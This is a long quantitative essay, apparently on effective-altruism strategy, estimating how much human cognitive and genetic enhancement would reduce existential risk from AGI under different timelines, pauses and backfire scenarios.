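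A population might also handle AI better if its voters, officials and engineers were a little more able. Bostrom mentions engineers and politicians among those who would benefit from his drug. Nobody has estimated this effect in microdooms. It is the strongest reason to think the table understates the value of a general gain, and the only one that doesn't depend on how many people choose safety careers.

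### Enhancement as a cause in its own right

Some effective altruists have proposed genetic enhancement as a general cause, with AI as one reason among several. Part of their case is that if parents are going to have one of several possible children, it is better to have the one likely to live best. They also argue that donors have neglected the genetic side of well-being. By one estimate, genetic differences account for 36% of the variation in well-being, but a donor can't work out from that figure how much well-being a programme could add, because it describes why people differ now. Critics ask who would decide which traits are desirable, given the history of eugenics.

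The other part is about the long-term future. Supporters argue that a more intelligent and more empathetic population would make fewer catastrophic mistakes. Their argument about AI, however, relies on a small group of exceptionally able scientists, which they concede would be easier to achieve than widespread adoption. A general programme for parents is therefore hard to justify on AI grounds alone, unless it also pays for the methods that such a group would need. *Techno-natalism* makes a different argument, that reproductive technology helps countries with low birth rates stay competitive. The technology's effect on whole populations is limited so far, though growing.

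The economic benefits of a small rise in IQ are much better documented than any effect on AI risk. *Lead-attributable productivity losses in low- and middle-income countries* (2025) estimates that the IQ lost to lead will cost a single year's cohort of children $305 billion to $499 billion in productivity, depending on the discount rate for future earnings. In LEEP's model, income makes up 84% of the benefit. The cost is $4.49 per year of healthy life or its equivalent (90% interval: $0.78 to $12.93).

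At that price, $1 million buys about 220,000 healthy years. In the first row of the table, the same money averts 0.09 microdooms, which in expectation saves about 700 people alive today, or some 28,000 healthy years if each has 40 left. For a donor who counts only people alive today, the effect on AI risk is worth about an eighth of the direct benefit, and less if few of the children go into AI safety. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could value the effect on AI risk more than the direct benefit, but would find ordinary safety work cheaper per microdoom than lead paint rules.

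## How delay changes the value

The price of an enhanced birth does not account for delay. A child born this year will not be doing research until the 2040s, and if AGI arrives first, that child cannot help prevent a catastrophe. Strong enhancement would take even longer, because the methods do not exist yet.

Benson-Tilsen built the most explicit model of this problem in a 2022 blog post, *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He imagines a plan that would stop AGI from destroying the world and asks how much it helps to begin earlier. Suppose the plan would finish in 2080 without a donor's help and in 2075 with it. The help matters only if AGI arrives between those dates, because any earlier the plan would be too late even with help, and any later it would succeed without it. The benefit of the help is therefore the probability that AGI arrives in those five years.

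Since nobody knows how long the plan would take, he averages over the possibilities:

*benefit = sum over every duration t of P(plan takes t years) × P(AGI arrives between s₁ + t and s₂ + t)*

Here s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates. For someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years, each year gained is worth one percentage point multiplied by the chance that the plan finishes within the century. More generally, a year gained is worth roughly the chance that AGI arrives in any one year around the finishing date. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is a third to a half of a percentage point per year gained, or 3,300 to 5,000 microdooms.

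### Twenty years to grow up, then ten stages

In his worked example, the plan is to create an enhancement method and let the enhanced people solve alignment. He assumes they can't solve it in the first 20 years after the method is ready. They then work through ten stages of research, one after another, each lasting two years on average. On average, they finish 40 years after the method is ready, with a 93% chance of finishing within 50 years.

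He sets the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, at 5%, which puts the median arrival just under 14 years away. He also assumes that AGI always brings ruin unless the plan has finished, and that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives.

| Year in which the method is ready | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 5 rather than 10 | 2.3 points |
| 5 rather than 15 | 4.2 points |
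| 10 rather than 15 | 1.8 points |
| 10 rather than 20 | 3.2 points |

At a hazard rate of 3%, moving the method from year 15 to year 10 saves 3.1 points instead of 1.8.

Benson-Tilsen says readers should scale these numbers down to account for the chance that AGI wouldn't cause ruin and the chance that the enhanced group never solves the problem. He also concedes that a gain of five or ten years may be implausible. When he cited the model again in 2026, writing as TsviBT, he called some of its background assumptions "rather questionable".

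He assumes, without discussing it, that the number of enhanced people doesn't affect how long the work takes. Ten of them would take as long as ten thousand, because the stages run in sequence. Uptake and the safety share, which determined the price of an enhanced birth, therefore matter only through the chance that the group succeeds at all.

### The value of one year

Benson-Tilsen's code computes the average numerically, but a constant hazard rate makes a formula possible. The chance of getting through a stretch of years without AGI then depends only on how long the stretch is, so each part of the wait can have its own factor:

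*benefit = (1 − h)^20 × (1 + 2λ)^(−10) × [(1 − h)^s₁ − (1 − h)^s₂]*

where h is the hazard rate and λ = −ln(1 − h) is the same rate in continuous form. The first factor is the chance that no AGI arrives while the children grow up. The second covers the research. A stage of random length that averages two years passes without AGI with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 2λ), and there are ten stages. The bracket is the chance that AGI arrives between years s₁ and s₂.

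At 5%, the first two factors are 0.358 and 0.377, which multiply to 0.135. For a start in year 10 rather than year 15, the bracket is 0.599 − 0.463, also about 0.135. Multiplying the two results gives the benefit in the table, 0.018.

A single grant is unlikely to gain five years, so the more useful case is a method that is ready in year 10 instead of year 11:

| Chance of AGI each year | Median arrival | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Microdooms averted by one year |
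|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 61% | 6,100 |
| 2% | 34 years | 36% | 7,300 |
| 5% | 14 years | 8% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.5% | 630 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.001% | 6 |

The value is highest when the hazard rate, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, is around 2%. At much lower rates, a year's head start rarely matters, and at much higher rates, AGI almost always arrives before year 50. Doubling the rate from 10% to 20% cuts the value a hundredfold, so a donor deciding whether to fund enhancement will learn more from a better estimate of the hazard rate than from a better estimate of any laboratory project's cost.

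Uncertainty about how long the research takes raises the value a little at low rates and a lot at high ones. If the research took exactly 20 years, a year gained would be worth 3,800 microdooms at 5% and about 3 at 20%. At 20%, much of the value comes from the chance that the enhanced researchers finish early.

All these figures still need to be multiplied by the chance that AGI would be catastrophic and the chance that the enhanced researchers would succeed where others had failed. If those chances are a half and a third, each figure falls to a sixth of its value, and a year gained is worth about 670 microdooms at 5%, 100 at 10% and one at 20%.

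The *FAQ* gives a quicker calculation for something that saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50. At a hazard rate of 5%, it reduces risk by 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, the reduction is about 1 point. Years 40 and 50 here are when the danger ends. If they were when the enhancement method became ready, the longer model would give reductions of only 0.7 points at 5% and 0.02 at 10%, because the enhanced people would still have to grow up and do the research.

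### What a constant rate assumes

A constant hazard rate is an odd belief to hold about AGI, because decades without AGI would not change the estimated chance of it arriving in the next year. Someone who assumes a 5% rate would still put that chance at 5% in 2060 if AGI hadn't arrived by then. The assumption simplifies the arithmetic, and it leaves a good deal of probability far in the future. Counting from the start of 2027, the chance that AGI arrives in the 2060s is 7.4% at a rate of 5% and 2% at a rate of 10%.

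An AGI forecast that peaks around 2030 puts more of the danger in the next few years and less in the 2060s. How much less depends on the forecast's tail, the probability it gives to AGI arriving late. A bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years leaves almost nothing after 2060. Most forecasters expect a much longer tail, because if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, people will probably conclude that an important idea is missing.

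### Forecasts that disagree by decades

The shortest prominent forecast is a recent one from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

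The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, a speed-up this large, this soon, had less than a 4% chance. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

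Others changed their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan that fails if AGI takes longer is as bad as one that needs more time than we have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published as much detail, so the two sides are partly arguing about different companies.

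Larger groups expect AGI later. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

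Fitting a constant hazard rate to each forecast gives a rough value for the same one-year gain, from a method ready in year 11 to one ready in year 10:

| Forecast | Hazard rate that fits | Microdooms averted by one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 | 31% to 60% | less than 0.02 |
| Metaculus, median October 2032 | 11% | 400 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2.1% to 2.2% | 7,300 |

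The experts' answers fit a constant rate well. They imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and another 40% over the following 50 years, which is a little over 2% a year in both periods. An earlier start is worth most at that rate. However, the survey is older than the METR report, and the institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

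The first row is almost certainly too low, because nobody who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 would still expect it at that pace in 2060 if it hadn't arrived. It is better to mix such a forecast with a slower one. Giving the AI Futures Project's forecast a weight of 90% and the expert panel's 10% yields 730 microdooms, nearly all from the panel's forecast. Weights of 99% and 1% yield 73. For anyone with short timelines, then, the value of enhancement is close to 7,300 microdooms multiplied by the probability that those timelines are wrong.

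Benson-Tilsen's forecast would give a higher figure than any row in the table. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) put the chance of AGI at 3% to 10% in the following 10 to 15 years and at 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. He said he had little basis for these numbers. If the probability in the second period is spread evenly, it comes to almost 1% a year, so a year gained would be worth about 9,000 microdooms. The 5% and 10% in his examples are deliberately more aggressive than what he believes.

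These forecasts also concern different events. Benson-Tilsen's model depends on the date of ruin, which could come years after AI first matches professionals, or never. AGI may also be safer if it arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts a lower risk of AI takeover in the later worlds, because society will have spent more on safety, learned more, and probably faced slower progress at the critical moment.

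If that trend continues, an AGI that arrives in the 2070s will be less likely to cause ruin than one that arrives in 2030, so the 7,300 figure should be cut more than the figures for short timelines. A 20% chance of catastrophe would reduce it to about 1,500 even if the enhanced researchers were certain to succeed. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers will never solve alignment would cut it little or not at all.

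### Too late to help?

The most common objection to enhancement is that AGI will arrive before the children grow up. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this objection, writing in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

Riccardo Zucco, who raised the objection, thought an enhanced person born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. TsviBT answered that 15 to 20 was more realistic, since the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at around 20. The difference matters more if AGI is near. Allowing 25 years instead of 15 lowers the value of a year gained by 40% at a hazard rate of 5%, by 65% at 10% and by 89% at 20%. The value would fall in the same way if doctors spent years checking the first enhanced children before other parents used the method, a delay that Benson-Tilsen's model does not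 include.

His main reply is that nobody should be confident, meaning something like above 80%, that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He argues that today's systems get most of their skill by absorbing what humans have already written, learn far less from each example than people do, and are poor at forming good new concepts. AI now speeds up AI research, but he expects it to speed up the most important research only a little, because writing code was never what limited that research.

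The METR report is evidence against the last point, but weaker than it first appears. Mother Jones says the doubled pace was measured from scores on well-specified tests. Benson-Tilsen has argued since 2023 that language models do best on short tasks that are easy to score, and that doing well on them doesn't show an ability to produce new ideas. A skeptic like him could accept that Anthropic's test scores are rising twice as fast and still expect AGI to be decades away. He would find it harder to explain AI that chose better research directions than Anthropic's own scientists, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

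His argument doesn't require him to be right on this point. An 80% chance of AGI within 15 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of just over 10% a year. At that rate, gaining a year would still avert about 600 microdooms before any scaling down. The objection is decisive only for people who are nearly certain that AGI will arrive soon, and who would still be nearly certain of that if the next ten years passed without it.

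Another reply, from TsviBT, is that donors can each decide reasonably and still neglect slow projects as a group. If every funder agrees that AGI is probably near and pays only for the few projects that look best on that assumption, a project that helps in 30 years gets nothing, even if it deserves a modest share. The share that enhancement deserves could still be small, and the argument weakens as other people start to fund enhancement.

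Forethought's note supports parts of both positions. Forethought thinks that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, and that people who can do direct research now are best placed to help at the short end of that range and funders at the long end. Enhanced children would be too young to help at any point in it. But Forethought also thinks that projects that take a long time to produce results are most valuable if AGI comes late, and that people cannot always postpone such work without losing something. Enhancement is a clear case, because a programme started in 2050 would not produce 20-year-olds until about 2070.

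Zucco proposed reversing the order, so that humanity first builds a safe AI and then uses it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. This order makes sense for anyone who expects today's researchers to succeed. It doesn't address Benson-Tilsen's concern, because he wants enhanced people precisely because he thinks humanity will fail to build a safe AI without them.

### Would adult methods be faster?

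A method that worked on adults would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up. In the model, that raises the value of a year gained from 4,000 to 11,300 microdooms at a hazard rate of 5%, from 630 to 5,200 at 10%, and from 6 to about 540 at 20%. People with short timelines therefore have much more reason than others to prefer adult methods.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with the logic. He says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for adult enhancement, if there were one. He estimates that adult methods would take decades without such a project, mainly because researchers would learn slowly. Geneticists can look for genes that raise intelligence by studying very large numbers of living people, but testing whether a treatment makes an adult brain work better requires treating a volunteer and waiting, perhaps for years if new ways of thinking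 take time to develop, for a single data point. Volunteers also get better at IQ tests with practice, which makes small gains hard to detect. Testing on animals wouldn't solve these problems, because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to people.

By contrast, he thinks reprogenetics can mostly skip this kind of testing, because its remaining problems are in stem-cell biology, where experiments are quicker and can be done on animals. This is too optimistic, because nobody has tested polygenic scores so far above the natural range, and researchers couldn't be sure the scores held there until the first such children grew up.

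In the model, if adult and embryo methods were equally likely to work, an adult method could be ready up to 20 years later and still do as much good. But adult methods may be only a fifth as likely to succeed, which seems fair given that nobody has identified a workable one. In that case, at a hazard rate of 5%, they would be worth less than embryo methods even if both were ready at the same time. At 10%, they would be worth more if they were ready less than about 5 years after embryo methods, and at 20%, less than about 13 years after.

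The case for adult methods is therefore strongest for people who think AGI is close, but their timelines also leave the least time to develop those methods. Adult enhancement wouldn't arrive by 2030 either, unless Benson-Tilsen's estimate of decades is far too long.

### A year sooner or a year's pause

If AGI is only a few years away, only a pause in AI development could give enhanced children time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen makes a pause the top priority for that reason. He thinks a pause only postpones the danger unless there is progress towards a lasting solution, and he sees enhancement as a way to use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also combine a pause with enhancement. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want an indefinite ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should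 guide the transition.

Benson-Tilsen's one-for-one exchange rate between a year's acceleration and a year's extra pause follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a solution will be ready in year T, and a pause removes all danger for L of the years before then. The chance of reaching the solution safely is

*(1 − h)^(T − L)*

Reducing T by one year has the same effect on this expression as increasing L by one year, because the expression depends only on the number of dangerous years. He had been more cautious in 2023, when he called reducing T by a year "almost as valuable" as increasing L by a year.

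The formula also shows that pausing and reaching the solution sooner each make the other more valuable. The table gives the value of reaching the solution in year 49 instead of year 50, for pauses of different lengths. In each case, an extra year of pause is worth the same as reaching the solution a year earlier.

| Length of pause | 5% hazard outside the pause | 10% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
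| None | 4,000 | 570 | 4 |
| 10 years | 6,800 | 1,600 | 33 |
| 20 years | 11,300 | 4,700 | 310 |
| 40 years | 31,500 | 38,700 | 26,800 |

At a hazard rate of 20%, a 40-year pause makes a year's progress on enhancement thousands of times more valuable. Donors who expect AGI very soon should therefore value enhancement in proportion to how likely they think a long pause is, and those who think one is politically impossible can mostly ignore enhancement. A campaign for a pause is also worth more if somebody is already working on a solution that will be ready before the pause ends. Governance grants and enhancement grants make each other more valuable, although they compete for the same donor's money.

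A real pause would reduce the risk without removing it. Benson-Tilsen hopes for a ban on some AGI research but doubts that it could stop all of it. If a pause cut the hazard rate from 10% to 2% instead of to zero, an extra year of pause would be worth 80% as much as reaching the solution a year sooner, as long as the solution still came after the pause ended. If the partial ban lasted until the solution was ready, reaching the solution a year sooner would be worth about 7,400 microdooms. That value wouldn't depend on a donor's current view of timelines, because the hazard rate during the ban would be 2% in any case.

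A pause could also be worth more than the formula estimates, because it gives ordinary alignment researchers and governments extra time as well. Anyone who thinks these groups might succeed should value a year of pause above a year of progress on enhancement.

Delay also has harms that acceleration does not. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, many from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure. If it would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths, the same number that a 7,750-microdoom reduction in risk would prevent in expectation among people alive today. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is less than ten years, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

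## Whether enhancement lowers or raises the risk

The cost estimates for enhanced births include the people who would go into AI safety but leave out those who would help build AGI. Enhancement would make both groups better at their work, so it could raise the risk that its supporters want to lower.

### The break-even ratio

For each enhanced person, the balance is

*net effect = a × b − c × d*

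Here a is the safety share and b is the number of microdooms that each safety worker averts. The capabilities share, c, is the fraction of enhanced people who do research that makes AI systems more powerful, and d is the number of microdooms that each of them adds. Enhancement lowers the risk only if

*b ÷ d > c ÷ a*

Suppose one enhanced person in 100 goes into safety and three go into capabilities. Then c ÷ a is 3, and enhancement lowers risk only if each safety worker averts more risk than three capabilities workers add. With the earlier inputs, 100 births cost $10 million and produce one safety researcher, who averts 58 microdooms. The table subtracts the harm done by the three capabilities workers.

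| Microdooms added by each capabilities worker | Net microdooms averted per 100 births | Price per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | $170,000 |
| 10 | 28 | $360,000 |
| 19 | 1 | $10 million |
| 20 | −2 | none, because the risk rises |
| 33 | −41 | none, because the risk rises |

With a rough guess at d, the last row seems possible. Suppose 30,000 people do the research that brings AGI closer, ten times the size of the safety field. One more ordinary worker would make ten years of progress arrive about three hours sooner. If losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point of risk, those three hours add 3.3 microdooms, and an enhanced worker with a multiplier of 10 adds 33. If losing a year adds only half a point, the enhanced worker adds about 17, and enhancement helps slightly.

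The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's drug, which averts about 173 microdooms in the logarithmic model by making safety researchers 1% better. But if AI developers also work 1% faster, ten years of progress arrives about five weeks sooner. The drug then lowers the overall risk only if losing a year of preparation raises it by less than 0.17 percentage points. AI research also needs chips, which the drug doesn't supply, so developers may speed up by only half as much. That would double the limit to about 0.35 points, which is still low.

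### Why Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen first defers to Yudkowsky's judgement and then applies Bostrom's reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent probably wouldn't lower the risk from AGI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He concedes this isn't a proof.

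His main argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery also requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. He thinks humanity gets only one chance to build AGI safely, because a failure would kill everyone, while people who are just trying to build it can fail many times and learn from each attempt. Extra brainpower should therefore help the people who want a safe outcome more than it helps everyone else.

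He also thinks enhancement would weaken the case for AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building AGI in the hope that it would cure them. Smarter AI developers might see the danger sooner, and the others would find it hard to keep up their morale if large numbers of obviously smarter people told them to stop. But the argument about curing diseases requires very wide uptake of enhancement, and the one about developers assumes that greater intelligence makes people see the danger.

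One commenter on his second essay doubts that assumption. The commenter estimates that roughly 6 or 7 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised from about 11 million), and says almost none of them are trying to reduce AI risk, even though the arguments are now widely known. The commenter gives the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't.

### Why it might hurt

Benson-Tilsen's second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects every reason he can think of why enhancement might raise the risk. He thinks restricting the technology to good people would be unworkable and wrong, so he assumes that anyone could use it. Under that assumption, a donor can't choose who benefits.

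He divides capabilities research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large and expensive training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Blue research depends more on hard thinking, so enhancement should speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because researchers can do it on ordinary computers, whereas Red research needs large data centres that governments can find. Red research benefits less directly from intelligence, but its money and status attract able people. Red companies might also hurry because they fear that enhanced people will replace or stop them, so some of the harm could come before any enhanced child grows up.

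Regulation would gain much less, because it depends on explaining the danger to people and giving them time to absorb it, and most of the voters and officials involved would be living adults without enhancement.

Extra brainpower may also help alignment research less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and combine the results, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems will appear only in an actual AGI. Progress on them requires learning one constraint after another, which is hard to divide among many people, and it takes patience and judgement as well as IQ. He concludes that alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from larger numbers of moderately able ones.

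If he is right, whether enhancement lowers or raises the risk could depend on the size of the gain. Embryo screening, which adds a few IQ points per child, could help AI capabilities more than safety, even if strong enhancement helped safety more. A small rise in IQ may still be worth having for reasons other than AI risk.

Benson-Tilsen's views on timelines also complicate his case. Enhanced children can affect AI risk only if AGI still hasn't arrived when they grow up. Governments might have banned it, in which case fewer of the children would work on it. Or nobody might have found the ideas it requires, which is his main reason for expecting long timelines. But then a generation of geniuses would be likely to find them, and each enhanced capabilities researcher could do far more harm than an ordinary one. Enhancement therefore looks safest if governments also ban AGI, as he wants them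 to.

He still favours enhancement. In the first essay he says he will probably keep working on it because he expects it to lower the risk. In the second he warns that he doesn't believe many of the reasons he lists, though some give him "real pause". In reply to the commenter, he said his most important open question was how good people's strategic judgement would be after a lot of enhancement. He guessed he would still value enhancement highly, and that how the children were brought up would also matter a great deal. He doesn't estimate the four quantities in the balance, so a reader could accept every argument in both essays and still not know whether enhancement lowers or raises the risk.

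### More intelligence without better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a more general worry in 2008, and *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) quotes their summary of it. They argue, roughly, that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do as much good, that science enables ever smaller groups to kill millions, and that a large population is bound to contain a few people who want to do that. Cognitive enhancement increases this danger by speeding up science. In their view, the danger remains until there is also effective moral enhancement, meaning biological or other ways to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice.

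Harris disputes the first step. He cites the vaccines that wiped out smallpox and the passenger who stopped a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009, probably saving all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such chances to save lives are rare, whereas most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all its cards stay in place, so removing one can bring it down.

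Benson-Tilsen starts from almost the same asymmetry and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both sides could be right, but about different dangers. Nuclear weapons already exist and using them takes no new ideas, so smarter people would add little to that threat and might help contain it. But smarter people could help build AGI, which doesn't exist yet.

Harris's other objections matter more for AI. He argues that delaying cognitive enhancement would lead to deaths that faster science could have prevented, and that incompetence may be as dangerous as malice. Few people building AGI want to kill anyone, and if they are wrong to expect it to turn out well, being kinder wouldn't correct the mistake. But more altruistic people might be more willing to turn down a large salary at an AI company, which would raise the safety share and lower the capabilities share.

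Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is a danger too. They say they don't want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and propose directing some of the science it speeds up towards moral enhancement. Fenton similarly argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that science sped up by cognitive enhancement could make large moral improvements possible. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon think cognitive and moral enhancement are connected in principle.

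The order in which IQ and wisdom increase still matters, and IQ has a head start. Geneticists can select for a trait only if they can measure it in very large numbers of people, and they have tests for IQ but nothing comparable for wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger of raising IQ first to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

### Speeding up everything at once

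A population that is more intelligent in general would presumably do everything faster, including medicine, weapons research, AI and safety work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that accelerating all technology equally will usually lower the total risk. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of catastrophe, and

*total risk = sum over technology levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)*

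Faster progress reduces the number of years spent at each level of technology. If technology eventually becomes safe, society reaches that point after less exposure to risk. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because the current yearly risk then continues forever.

In their second model, the yearly risk first rises and then falls. It falls because people give up more income for safety as they get richer, since an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more. In a simulation with a risk of 0.1% a year today, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 700 microdooms per year skipped.

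But the result holds only if the acceleration is balanced. If technology speeds up while some sources of safety improve no faster than before, the total risk can rise, and in one of the paper's examples long-term survival becomes impossible. Benson-Tilsen's worry about regulation fits this case, because officials and voters would learn about AI no faster than before. The policy model also assumes that governments trade off safety against consumption sensibly, and bad enough policy can overturn the result.

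The biggest complication for AI is the kind of risk involved. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, while building the first AGI is at least partly a step risk. Going faster reduces a state risk but not a step risk, since the same step still has to happen. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive, but they don't claim that faster is always better. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that slowing down usually increases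 the danger, which is a stronger claim than the economists make.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the objection that their result breaks down if the danger peaks high enough, as it might with AGI. A high peak alone doesn't overturn the result, because going faster also shortens the time spent at the peak. But going faster also leaves less time to prepare. In the simulation, skipping a year lowers the risk by about 700 microdooms, or 0.07 percentage points. If losing a year of alignment work adds more than that to the risk from AGI, the jump does more harm than good.

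In Gan's model (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026), safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous, so a delay helps only if developers use it for safety research. In a scenario that draws on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed. It falls to 8% if the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path with every milestone delayed by the length of that head start. Any computing power the path doesn't need also goes to safety research. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work. Making everyone more intelligent wouldn't give safety research the same head start.

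A donor can instead try to change which technologies come first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as directing scientists' effort towards goals other than faster progress, without slowing science down. Safety grants do this directly, while open-access enhancement lets the enhanced people choose what to work on.

### Safety grants that backfire

Safety grants can also raise the risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came largely from researchers who cared about safety. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which greatly increased commercial interest in AI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, has argued that it sped up AI only slightly, because others would soon have developed it anyway.

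Funders can also help capabilities more directly. In 2017, Coefficient Giving awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the funder's head at the time joined OpenAI's board. The funder hoped to influence how a leading developer handled safety. OpenAI already had wealthy backers, so the grant may not have sped it up much, but it is hard to tell whether the influence was worth even a small speedup.

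The balance for an ordinary safety career is

*net effect = b − k × d*

where k is how much the person's work also speeds up capabilities, compared with the work of a full-time capabilities researcher. With the earlier guesses, b is 5.8 and d is 3.3. Even if k were 1, so that a safety researcher sped up AI as much as a capabilities researcher, the career would still avert 2.5 microdooms, at about $1.6 million each instead of $690,000. The sign changes only when k is above 1.7. Most safety work probably has a much lower k, but a single widely used technique could have a very high one. For anyone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that today's alignment research averts almost nothing, b is close to zero and even a small k makes the career harmful.

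He also argues in his second essay that building an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger would probably require dangerous capabilities advances along the way. Enhancement could then speed up alignment and capabilities equally and still leave alignment behind.

Policy grants can backfire by giving another developer the lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer pause by one country could let a less careful developer build AGI first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that slowing technology in general can prolong dangerous conditions, though they say their argument doesn't count against regulating specific risky technologies. Their argument therefore applies more to a general slowdown of science than to AI licensing.

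A grantmaker can include the chance that a policy raises the risk in the estimate for a policy grant. The earlier $2 million campaign for a licensing law would avert 10 microdooms if the law were certain to lower the risk. If there is a 25% chance that the law would instead raise the risk by the same amount, the campaign averts 5 microdooms, and the cost per microdoom doubles to $400,000.

### When the sign matters most

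If an intervention has a probability p of averting B microdooms and otherwise adds H, its expected effect is

*p × B − (1 − p) × H*

A programme breaks even when p = H ÷ (B + H), where p is the probability that it helps, B is the possible benefit and H is the possible harm. If the benefit and harm are equal, the donor needs to be more than 50% confident that the programme will help. If the possible harm is three times the possible benefit, the donor needs to be more than 75% confident. The table shows what a donor loses by being five percentage points too optimistic about a programme with 1,000 microdooms at stake either way.

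| Chance that it helps | Expected microdooms averted | After lowering the chance by five points | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 800 | 11% |
| 80% | 600 | 500 | 17% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 55% | 100 | 0 | all of it |
| 52% | 40 | −60 | all of it, and the risk rises |

If the probability that enhancement lowers the risk is 60%, an error of five percentage points distorts the estimate as much as getting the cost wrong by a factor of two. Near 50%, whether enhancement lowers or raises the risk matters more than anything else in the calculation. Cheaper births or higher uptake enlarge the programme's effect, whether helpful or harmful, so a donor who is wrong about the direction does more harm by funding a more efficient method.

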